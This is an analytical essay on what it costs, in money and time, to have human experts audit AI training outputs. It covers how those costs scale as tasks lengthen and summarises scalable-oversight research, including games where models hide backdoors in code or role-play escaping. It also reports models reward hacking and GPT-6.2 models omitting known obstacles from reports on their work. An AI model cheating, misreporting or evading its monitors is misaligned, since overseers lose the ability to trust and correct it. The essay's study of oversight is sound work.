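Using three graders per item triples the cost, to $322,000 per checkpoint for the five-point margin. It does not reduce the main source of error in a small sample, which is chance in which outputs the developer drew. Spending the same money on single reviews of 1,152 outputs would cut the margin to 2.9 points. Extra graders are useful when individual verdicts are unreliable. With the $50 fixed cost and 80% pass rate assumed earlier, three-grader labels cost about $1,110 each, and 20 checkpoints cost $8.5 million, or 1.7% of the run.

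Rare failures make random sampling very expensive. If one passing output in 100 is bad, reviewers need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If one in 1,000 is bad, they need to check about 3,000, which costs $840,000. Estimating that 0.1% rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 15,400 expert reviews and cost $4.3 million per checkpoint.

When failures are this rare, grading mistakes matter more than sampling error. About 15 of those 15,400 outputs would be bad. If experts wrongly rejected 5% of the good ones, which is optimistic given how often GDPval's graders disagreed, they would also raise about 770 false alarms. Sending every rejection to a second expert would add only about 5% to the cost, but it wouldn't catch bad outputs that the first expert passed. A developer should probably use targeted searches to find examples of such rare failures, and accept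 that the searches won't give a reliable failure rate.

An audit also needs more reviews if it has to measure many kinds of work separately. If a developer spreads 384 reviews over GDPval's 44 occupations, each occupation gets about nine, and the margin of error within an occupation is about 33 points. A model could start producing bad legal memos while the overall average barely moved. A five-point margin in every occupation takes about 16,900 reviews per checkpoint.

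A cheaper plan is to group the occupations into ten families and audit one family thoroughly at each checkpoint. Over 20 checkpoints, each family gets two full audits, still for $2.1 million in total, though a problem could go unnoticed for up to ten checkpoints. The developer can also vary the precision. Using the five-point margin at 18 checkpoints and the two-point margin at the two that look most suspicious would cost $3.3 million.

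The table compares what each design would cost with the cost of a $490 million training run. It uses 109 minutes per review except in the last row, where experts read the full transcript of an agent run.

| Design | Reviews per checkpoint | Weeks for 50 experts | Cost per checkpoint | Cost of 20 checkpoints | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point margin | 384 | 0.7 | $107,000 | $2.1 million | 0.4% |
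| Two-point margin | 2,400 | 4.4 | $670,000 | $13.4 million | 2.7% |
| Five-point margin, three graders | 1,152 | 2.1 | $322,000 | $6.4 million | 1.3% |
| Two-point margin, three graders | 7,200 | 13 | $2.0 million | $40 million | 8% |
| Failure rate of 0.1%, measured to within half its size | 15,400 | 28 | $4.3 million | $86 million | 18% |
| Five-point margin in each of 44 occupations | 16,900 | 31 | $4.7 million | $95 million | 19% |
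| Five-point margin, 500,000-token transcripts | 384 | 10 | $1.5 million | $31 million | 6% |

### Review and compute on one task

The comparison looks quite different for a single training task. Erdil and colleagues assume that the model attempts each task 64 times, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, so that the algorithm can compare the attempts. Each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and they price these at $15 per million, what xAI charged for Grok 4's output in August 2025:

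64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

One attempt therefore costs $7.50. Based on GDPval's review time, one review costs $280, or 58% of the cost of all 64 attempts, and reviewing all 64 would cost about 37 times as much as generating them. Reading one 500,000-token transcript in full would cost about $4,000, more than eight times the compute cost of all 64 attempts.

The result depends heavily on the price of tokens. The Decoder gives 2026 output prices per million tokens of $6 for Grok 4.5, $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. At those prices the 64 attempts would cost $192, $800 or $1,600. One 109-minute review would cost about one and a half times as much as the attempts at the lowest price, and about a sixth as much at the highest.

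A laboratory also doesn't pay list price for its own model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If that margin applied to Opus 4.8's tokens, $800 worth at list price would cost Anthropic about $120, and a review would cost more than twice as much as the computing. Erdil and colleagues use list prices because the same chips could be serving paying customers. This seems reasonable for Anthropic, which says in the filing that customers want more computing than it has.

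Nobody needs to review all 64 attempts. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2% to 3% of the time, or one or two attempts in 64. At that pass rate, an expert could check every pass for $280 to $560. Those passes are worth checking because the algorithm learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts, so if the only successful one cheated, it will reinforce the cheating. On a task with a 70% pass rate, around the point where a laboratory might drop it as too easy, checking every pass would cost about $12,600.

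A review can pay for itself by preventing wasted compute. Erdil and colleagues assume that laboratories use each task in five runs, for a total of $2,400. An expert who finds a broken grader after the first run saves up to $1,920 on the other four. A $280 review is worthwhile if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding such a fault, before counting the harm of training a model to cheat. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken, but one review of one attempt wouldn't find every fault, and repairing the task also costs money.

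Over a whole training run, a developer can afford to have experts estimate how often the proxy is wrong, but not to have them replace it. The Decoder reports that xAI's reinforcement learning for Grok 4.5 covered hundreds of thousands of tasks. At 64 attempts each, 200,000 tasks would produce 12.8 million attempts and cost $96 million on Erdil and colleagues' original figures. The 7,680 reviews in a 20-checkpoint audit would cover about one attempt in 1,700 and add 2.2% to that cost.

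Comparing the costs of review and generation with the cost of human labour helps explain why review is relatively so expensive. In TasteVal, the test of choosing AI experiments, the best model cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. In GDPval, review took 27% as long as the work. If both figures held for one eight-hour task, a person would cost about $1,230, the model about $41 and the review about $330, eight times as much as the model.

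But the two sets of tasks differ. TasteVal's runs were AI research that could last up to 120 hours, while GDPval's tasks were office work averaging under seven hours. The TasteVal figure also comes from a 2026 model that beat the experts, whereas GDPval's graders mostly read the work of weaker models, whose mistakes may have been quicker to spot. The factor of eight is therefore only an illustration. To find the real factor, a developer would need to measure both costs on the same tasks.

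### Does human data already cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that laboratories already spend more on human work than on computing. If they are right, an audit would be a small addition to a large existing expense. They estimated the 2024 revenue of major data vendors, such as Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared it with the total cost of computing for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times as large.

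This comparison sets nearly all of the vendors' revenue against a small part of what laboratories spent on computing. The revenue includes work for other customers, for experiments and for models that were never released. Zhu and Kang's computing figure covers only final training runs, and they say that it excludes earlier research and the cost of building data centres. If final runs made up 10% of spending on research computing at all these companies, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, vendor revenue would be about 0.3 times that spending. If they made up 23%, as at MiniMax, it would be about 0.7 times. Human data would cost less than computing in both cases.

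Zhu and Kang also report that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They say Mercor's growth largely explains the first figure and don't expect it to continue. The 88-fold figure is hard to believe for the whole industry. Scale and Surge had combined revenues of about $2 billion on the figures given earlier, so 88-fold growth would imply only about $24 million the year before. The 88 may be an average of the companies' growth rates, in which case a tiny company that grew a hundredfold could outweigh the large ones.

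Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume that each human-labelled sample would cost $100. MiniMax trained its M1 model on 140,000 samples with about $500,000 of compute. Human labels for those samples would cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 annotations would cost $60,000, or 167 times its $360 of compute. They point out that the data would still cost more than the compute if the real price per label were ten times lower.

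The price per sample could be lower still. Data would cost as much as computing at $3.57 per sample for MiniMax and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. Samples from an existing dataset or another model's output could easily cost less than that, and MiniMax didn't say what it paid. The result also depends on the comparison chosen. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, ten times the hypothetical $14 million.

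Company accounts are better evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The remaining $5.32 billion covered everything else, including salaries, marketing and human data, so human data must have cost less than computing. But the computing figure includes serving customers, so it doesn't establish whether human data also cost less than research computing alone.

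Spending on training tasks gives a more direct comparison. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments during the following year. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that Anthropic put at least $5.93 billion of computing into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic spent $500 million on environments in those six months, that would be about a twelfth of that computing estimate. But Anthropic had only discussed the $1 billion, and may have spent more or less.

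Barber and Denain put OpenAI's research computing at about $19 billion for 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives $19 billion as the upper end of what OpenAI expected to spend on training in 2026, so the two figures probably come from the same projections. Mercor's sales to all makers of foundation models were about $560 million in the first half of 2026, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on research computing in those months. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending is growing fourfold a year.

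Kandpal and Raffel (2025) make a similar-sounding claim in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, but theirs is about what laboratories ought to pay. They studied 64 language models from 2016 to 2024 and estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the training text from scratch. To keep the estimate low, they assumed that people write 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which comes to about $2 per thousand words. For most of the models, the text would still cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much.

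The true cost of writing such text would be far higher. This method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopædia Britannica* at about $86,000, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. Laboratories took most of the text from the web for almost nothing, so these sums indicate how much unpaid work the models rely on but say little about laboratories' budgets. They also cover ordinary writing, whereas an audit needs a small amount of expert judgement at about 40 times the hourly rate.

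The useful comparison for an audit budget is with what laboratories choose to buy. The 20-checkpoint audit with a two-point margin would cost 1.3% of $1 billion in environment spending. With a five-point margin, it would cost about as much as one of the larger quarterly contracts that environment vendors described to Barber and Denain, which are often worth seven figures.

### Money, people and turnaround

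At GDPval's review times, the main constraint is having enough qualified people available when they are needed. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would take about 100 days on 100,000 chips, so twenty evenly spaced checkpoints would be about five days apart. Fifty experts working 20 hours a week could just about keep up with those checkpoints at the five-point margin. At the two-point margin, they would take 87 weeks to review a run that took less than 15, so the developer would need about 300 experts.

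Three hundred experts working 20 hours a week would use about 1% of the half a million expert hours that vendors may supply weekly. One laboratory could probably hire that many for general professional work, but several laboratories auditing at once would compete for the same people. In a field as narrow as condensed-matter physics, 384 reviews could take every available expert hour for about ten days.

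Higher rates would matter much less than a shortage. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report based on The Information's coverage. Some of that increase may come from selling things other than experts' hours. If it all came from taking a larger share of what buyers pay for experts' time, an expert paid $100 an hour would cost the buyer $227 an hour, and the 20-checkpoint audit with the five-point margin would still cost about $3.2 million.

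Waiting for the results can cost far more than the reviews. On these assumptions, the run uses about $4.8 million of computing a day. Pausing it for the three and a half days that fifty experts need would leave $17 million of computing idle, about eight times the cost of reviewing all 20 checkpoints. The laboratory could reduce this loss by using the chips for experiments in the meantime. That should often be possible, since most research computing goes to work other than final runs. If the laboratory keeps training instead, it risks losing those days' work only if the audit finds a serious problem.

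A developer can get results faster by paying experts to be available. Booking 384 people for a full eight-hour day at every checkpoint would cost about $9.5 million over the run, or 1.9% of the run's cost, and each person could finish one review that morning. Most of that money would pay for waiting time, and recruiting and calibrating 384 suitable experts would be much harder than paying them. But booking them for the whole run would cost less than a single pause of three and a half days with the chips idle.

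Hiring more experts doesn't speed up a label that requires one person to read a full 500,000-token transcript. The reading takes an expert more than four working days, so the label would be ready at about the same time as the next checkpoint.

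## Whether expert evaluation can keep up with more capable systems

An audit of 384 reviews currently costs little compared with a large training run, because GDPval's experts could judge a typical output in under two hours. But AI systems are taking on longer tasks, and METR's time horizon has been doubling every few months. If developers train systems on longer tasks, each review will probably take longer.

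### A simple projection

Suppose that review time stays a fixed share of task length, and that the tasks in an audit get longer as fast as the time horizon does. After m months, the review time is

t = r × H × 2^(m/D)

where r is the review ratio, H is the length of a typical task today, and D is the number of months that task length takes to double. In GDPval, r was 0.27 and H was 6.7 hours, which gives a review of 109 minutes. The number of labels stays at 384, however large the training run.

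If task length doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as long in three years. A typical task would then take a person about 3,400 hours, or 1.7 years of full-time work. A review would take 930 hours and cost $143,000 at the billed rate of $154 an hour. Auditing one checkpoint would cost $55 million instead of $107,000.

Training would also cost more by then. If the cost of a $500 million run grows 2.4-fold a year, it reaches $6.9 billion after three years, and the audit's share of it rises from about 0.02% to 0.8%. The share would be 1.4% if costs grew 2.0-fold a year and 0.4% if they grew 3.1-fold, the ends of the 95% confidence interval that Cottier and colleagues give for this growth rate. A laboratory could afford one such audit, but auditing 20 checkpoints would cost $1.1 billion, or 16% of the cost of the run.

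The result depends heavily on both growth rates. The table repeats the calculation with a doubling time of 196 days, and with review time growing only as the square root of task length, so that a task four times as long takes twice as long to review. It also includes a doubling time of 3.6 months, the fastest recent estimate.

| Doubling time of task length | Growth of review time | Hours per label | Cost per checkpoint | Share of run, one checkpoint | Share of run, 20 checkpoints |
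|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 1.8 | $107,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 3.6 months | Proportional | 1,860 | $110 million | 1.6% | 32% |
| 4 months | Proportional | 930 | $55 million | 0.8% | 16% |
| 196 days | Proportional | 87 | $5.2 million | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| 4 months | Square root | 41 | $2.4 million | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| 196 days | Square root | 13 | $0.7 million | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The audit's share rises whenever review time grows faster than 2.4-fold a year. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year, so the share holds steady only if review time grows in proportion to task length raised to the power 0.42, slightly slower than the square root.

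### Turnaround fails first

Even in the 930-hour case, the developer would run out of time well before it ran out of money. A full-time reader would need 23 weeks to produce one label, and a contractor working 20 hours a week would need 46.

In the audit priced earlier, checkpoints were five days apart, which gives a full-time reader about 29 working hours to review each one. If review time doubled every four months, a review would take longer than that in about 16 months. Auditing a checkpoint would then still cost only 0.1% as much as the run. After 33 months, one review would take longer than the 100-day run.

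Throughput would also be a problem. An audit of 384 labels, at 930 hours each, would take 357,000 hours. Twenty audits during a 100-day run would use half a million hours a week, roughly what data vendors now supply to all their customers combined. If condensed-matter physicists supply 500 hours a week, they would need almost 14 years to audit one checkpoint.

Laboratories already train new models faster than experts could evaluate them in 23-week reviews. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An expert who began a 23-week review of the first model in July would not have finished before the third was trained.

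METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because its own AI was helping with the research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, evaluators will have less time to check each model before the next arrives. Longer outputs would make this harder because they take more time to audit.

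### How far to trust the projection

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, close to the 196-day case. After METR revised its estimates in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. The same essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. Growth apparently hadn't slowed by November, when METR updated its figures again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months and that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

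These measurements are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, equal to about 15 months of growth if the value doubles every four months. METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. It has since added longer tasks, but most of the figures for how long they take humans are estimates, according to Faisal.

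METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points, and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An expert in contract law may therefore have to review output from much shorter tasks than a software engineer does.

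The outputs in an audit also don't have to be as long as the horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data that Google and OpenAI published on their researchers' real work. He found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 33-fold difference would delay the projection by only 20 months, but Naam argues that the gap is widening.

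Other evidence from OpenAI suggests longer outputs are becoming more common anyway. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of four- to eight-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. In GDPval, handing a task to a model saved time if the model's success rate was above about 27%, so delegating these research tasks would have wasted researchers' time in March but was probably worthwhile by October.

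Starting the projection from GDPval's tasks could even understate the cost. If a developer audited outputs that would take a person a 40-hour week to produce, then at a ratio of 0.27 each review would take about 11 hours today, and each checkpoint would cost about $640,000. The developer chooses which tasks to train on, so it has some control over how fast this cost grows.

### The case that checking can keep up

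Some AI safety researchers have long hoped to solve this problem through scalable oversight, a family of methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Leike and Christiano each led a 2018 proposal for such a method. Success depends partly on work being easier to check than to do, on dividing up the work, and on better AI providing better tools for checking.

There is decent evidence that checking takes proportionally less time as tasks get longer. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, grading took days for work that takes people months. If one paper represents 1,000 hours of human work, a fixed ratio of 0.27 predicts a 270-hour review. The square-root rule predicts 22 hours, or just under three working days, which is much closer to what happened. First Proof's reviews were also short compared with the months some contributors had spent on their problems. Much research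 work goes into failed ideas that a referee doesn't have to read.

But Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote weak papers, which experts can reject without checking every detail. And an auditor who has to look for cheating in transcripts must also read through the failed ideas. Epoch AI found that transcripts were growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a transcript that takes 5.2 hours to read today would take 650 hours in three years. The square-root rule with a four-month doubling implies 2.8-fold growth a year, and the proportional rule implies eightfold. The square-root rule is therefore more believable for audits of finished work than for audits that involve reading whole transcripts.

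Dividing the reading among several experts would reduce turnaround, though at a price. Suppose one person would need T hours to review an output. Instead, g people each read an equal part, and then every pair spends c hours working out how their two parts fit together. The turnaround is

T/g + c(g − 1)

With T at 930 hours and c at one hour, about 30 readers give the fastest result. Each would work for 60 hours, finishing in a week and a half instead of 23 weeks. But together they would spend 1,800 hours, which would raise the cost of auditing a checkpoint from $55 million to $106 million.

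A pair of readers might also need far more than an hour. METR doesn't count work that splits easily as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. As the time horizon rises, readers will therefore have to evaluate more of the work that is hardest to divide among them.

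Tools would have to double an expert's speed every four months to offset eightfold annual growth. The assistant for reviewing court judgments raised correct decisions per hour by about 40%, which would offset two months of that growth. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, the four reviewers with an audit agent found 14 times as many planted errors per hour as the four without one. If that result held up in a larger study, it would offset 15 months of growth, but the next 15 months would require another improvement of the same size.

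Tools have helped most where software can confirm the result. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 300 lines an hour, reading it would take about 250 hours instead of 58,000. Lean can check the short version as strictly as the long one, so it would catch any mistake made in the shortening. But a model that shortens a 500-page legal analysis might leave out the one paragraph that was wrong, and no software would detect the omission.

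Models also seem to be weaker judges when answers can't be checked automatically. In METR's November tests, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Experts need the most help with this kind of judgement, so the result is a reason to doubt that tools will improve as fast as the systems they check.

### The case that it cannot

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) argues that people can't simply keep evaluating AI systems directly, because frequent human evaluation is expensive and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate whatever the budget. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding that human oversight scales worst for tasks that are easy to do and hard to verify. It also cites the legal scholar Kolt, who concludes that human oversight is inadequate on its own because agents act too fast and in too many places.

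One version of the argument is that serious errors increasingly lie in how parts of an output connect. For example, a single sign error undermined three of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, and only someone who knew another part of the codebase could see the duplicated function in METR's coding study. An output with ten parts has 45 pairs that could conflict, and one with 40 parts has 780. Experts don't need to check every pair, since most parts of a report or program have little to do with one another. Nobody has measured what share of faults in very long outputs involve connections between parts, which would largely determine whether experts can check an output by reading different parts in parallel.

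A second worry is that systems will become better than the people judging them. This may already be happening in a few areas of mathematics, where some specialists can't follow AI papers on problems they know well. It hasn't happened in most ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own staff's tasks met its standard for employees. METR's staff likewise found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use. But experts may not stay comfortably ahead for long. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

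AI systems may become harder to evaluate before they surpass the experts who evaluate them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents still often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An expert who could once have started from the model's own account of what went wrong now has to look for the problems, so the review ratio could rise even if tasks stayed the same length.

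### Judges weaker than the system

There is some quantitative research on what happens when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. The chance that the Guard wins is

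P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H is Houdini's rating and E_G is the Guard's. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. In theory, a model needs some minimum ability to play a game at all, and above that minimum it improves steadily until more ability stops helping. How much each side gains from more ability differs between games. In Debate, a judge has to pick the right answer after hearing two models argue. More capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

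Backdoor Code is closer to code review. Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard looks for it. Here Houdini gained more from extra ability than the Guard did. Stronger models were more likely to produce a program whose hidden fault worked, but they weren't better at hiding faults. Engels and colleagues say the faults were often obvious to humans, and each was in a single short program.

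Engels and colleagues then consider a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Three steps that each work 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each one but creates more chances to fail, so the researchers looked for the best number of steps. When the strongest system was 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames (a role-play about an AI trying to escape). The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

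These odds are poor for replacing experts with a chain of models, although the games involve an opponent that is trying to win. Much of what auditors look for, such as sloppy work that happens to pass its tests, can occur without one. The Guards were also models, so the results don't show how a human expert with several hours and good tools would do. More encouragingly, the success rate in Debate was more than five times that in Wargames at the same gap in ability, so how a check is set up can matter a great deal. METR is working on a related question, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists scaling laws for automated monitors among its aims.

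A human expert's ability hardly changes from one model generation to the next. In Debate, a laboratory could improve its checks by using a stronger judge, but to improve gold labels it would have to find better experts or give its current ones better tools.

### Whether agents also get dearer to run

Reviews would look cheaper by comparison if agents also became more expensive on long tasks. A useful measure is the cost of a run divided by the hours a person would need for the same task. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks, as read from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of the model. These figures are rough because METR partly estimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

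At those rates and a review ratio of 0.27, a 45-minute task costs about $10 to run and about $31 to review. A two-hour task costs $240 to run and $83 to review. Review therefore costs about three times as much as the run for the shorter task and about a third as much for the longer one.

METR has also looked for the budget at which people become cheaper than agents. The Decoder reports that in the contest to speed up the training of a small language model, this point was between $0 and $3,300, depending on the agent's model. When METR carefully checked the apparent gains made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, they turned out to be random noise. A developer that doesn't pay for such checks might mistake noise for progress.

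But newer models cost much less relative to the length of task they can do. Claude Opus 4.7's MirrorCode run cost between 37 cents and about $3 per human hour, far below the GPT-5 figures, although a task with such a clear target may be unusually cheap. Agent spending is still rising quickly at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% from September. That figure covers all use, so the increase could reflect more runs rather than more expensive ones. The same money would buy just under 16 hours of expert review, so spending as much on review as on agents would mean employing roughly two full-time reviewers for each researcher.

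Expensive agents would make an audit a smaller share of the total bill, but they would not change how many hours the experts need. A 930-hour review would still take 23 weeks.

### When audits fall behind

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even when experts are available, because a company may decide that oversight costs too much or takes too long. A developer whose audits are falling behind has several better options than dropping them.

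AI development can slow down to wait for each audit, but this quickly becomes impractically expensive. A $6.9 billion run lasting 100 days uses $69 million of computing a day, so a 23-week pause could leave as much as $11 billion of computing idle, more than the cost of the run itself. Slowing the growth of capabilities would help much more. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, a review in three years would take 41 hours instead of 930.

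A laboratory that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, so most proposals for a slowdown involve the whole industry. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano now wants to go further and pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. These proposals respond to much larger dangers than late audits, but they would also give auditors more time.

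A developer can shorten the tasks on its own. With five days between checkpoints and a review ratio of 0.27, one full-time reader can judge a task that would take a human up to about 106 hours before the next checkpoint. The developer could train only on tasks below that limit, or make agents deliver longer work in stages with a written account of how the stages fit together. Experts couldn't review each stage while the agent worked on the next, since Opus 4.7 finished its whole MirrorCode task in 14 hours. But several experts could review different stages at once, and the written account might save them time working out how the stages connect. However, an audit of short tasks may provide little evidence of how the system behaves on long ones.

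A developer can also keep training before the audit results arrive, saving each checkpoint so that it can return to an earlier one if the audit finds serious reward hacking. Late results can still help it decide whether to release the model, and can reveal a broken proxy reward before the next run uses it. Continuing to train is much riskier if the developer is already using the model to build its successor, because by the time the results arrive, a faulty model may have written code or chosen experiments that other systems depend on.

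Accepting a wider margin of error saves money but not time. If reviews took 512 times as long and the audit budget grew only as fast as the cost of training, the developer could afford about ten labels per checkpoint instead of 384, and the margin of error would grow from five percentage points to about 30. Even if experts found nothing wrong with those ten outputs, up to 26% of all outputs could still be bad. The first label would still take 23 weeks.

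A sensible compromise would be to keep most training tasks short enough for experts to review between checkpoints, and to have them review a few very long outputs in full before release. Ten reviews of 930 hours each would cost about $1.4 million, which is trivial next to a $6.9 billion run, but they would delay the release by at least 23 weeks.
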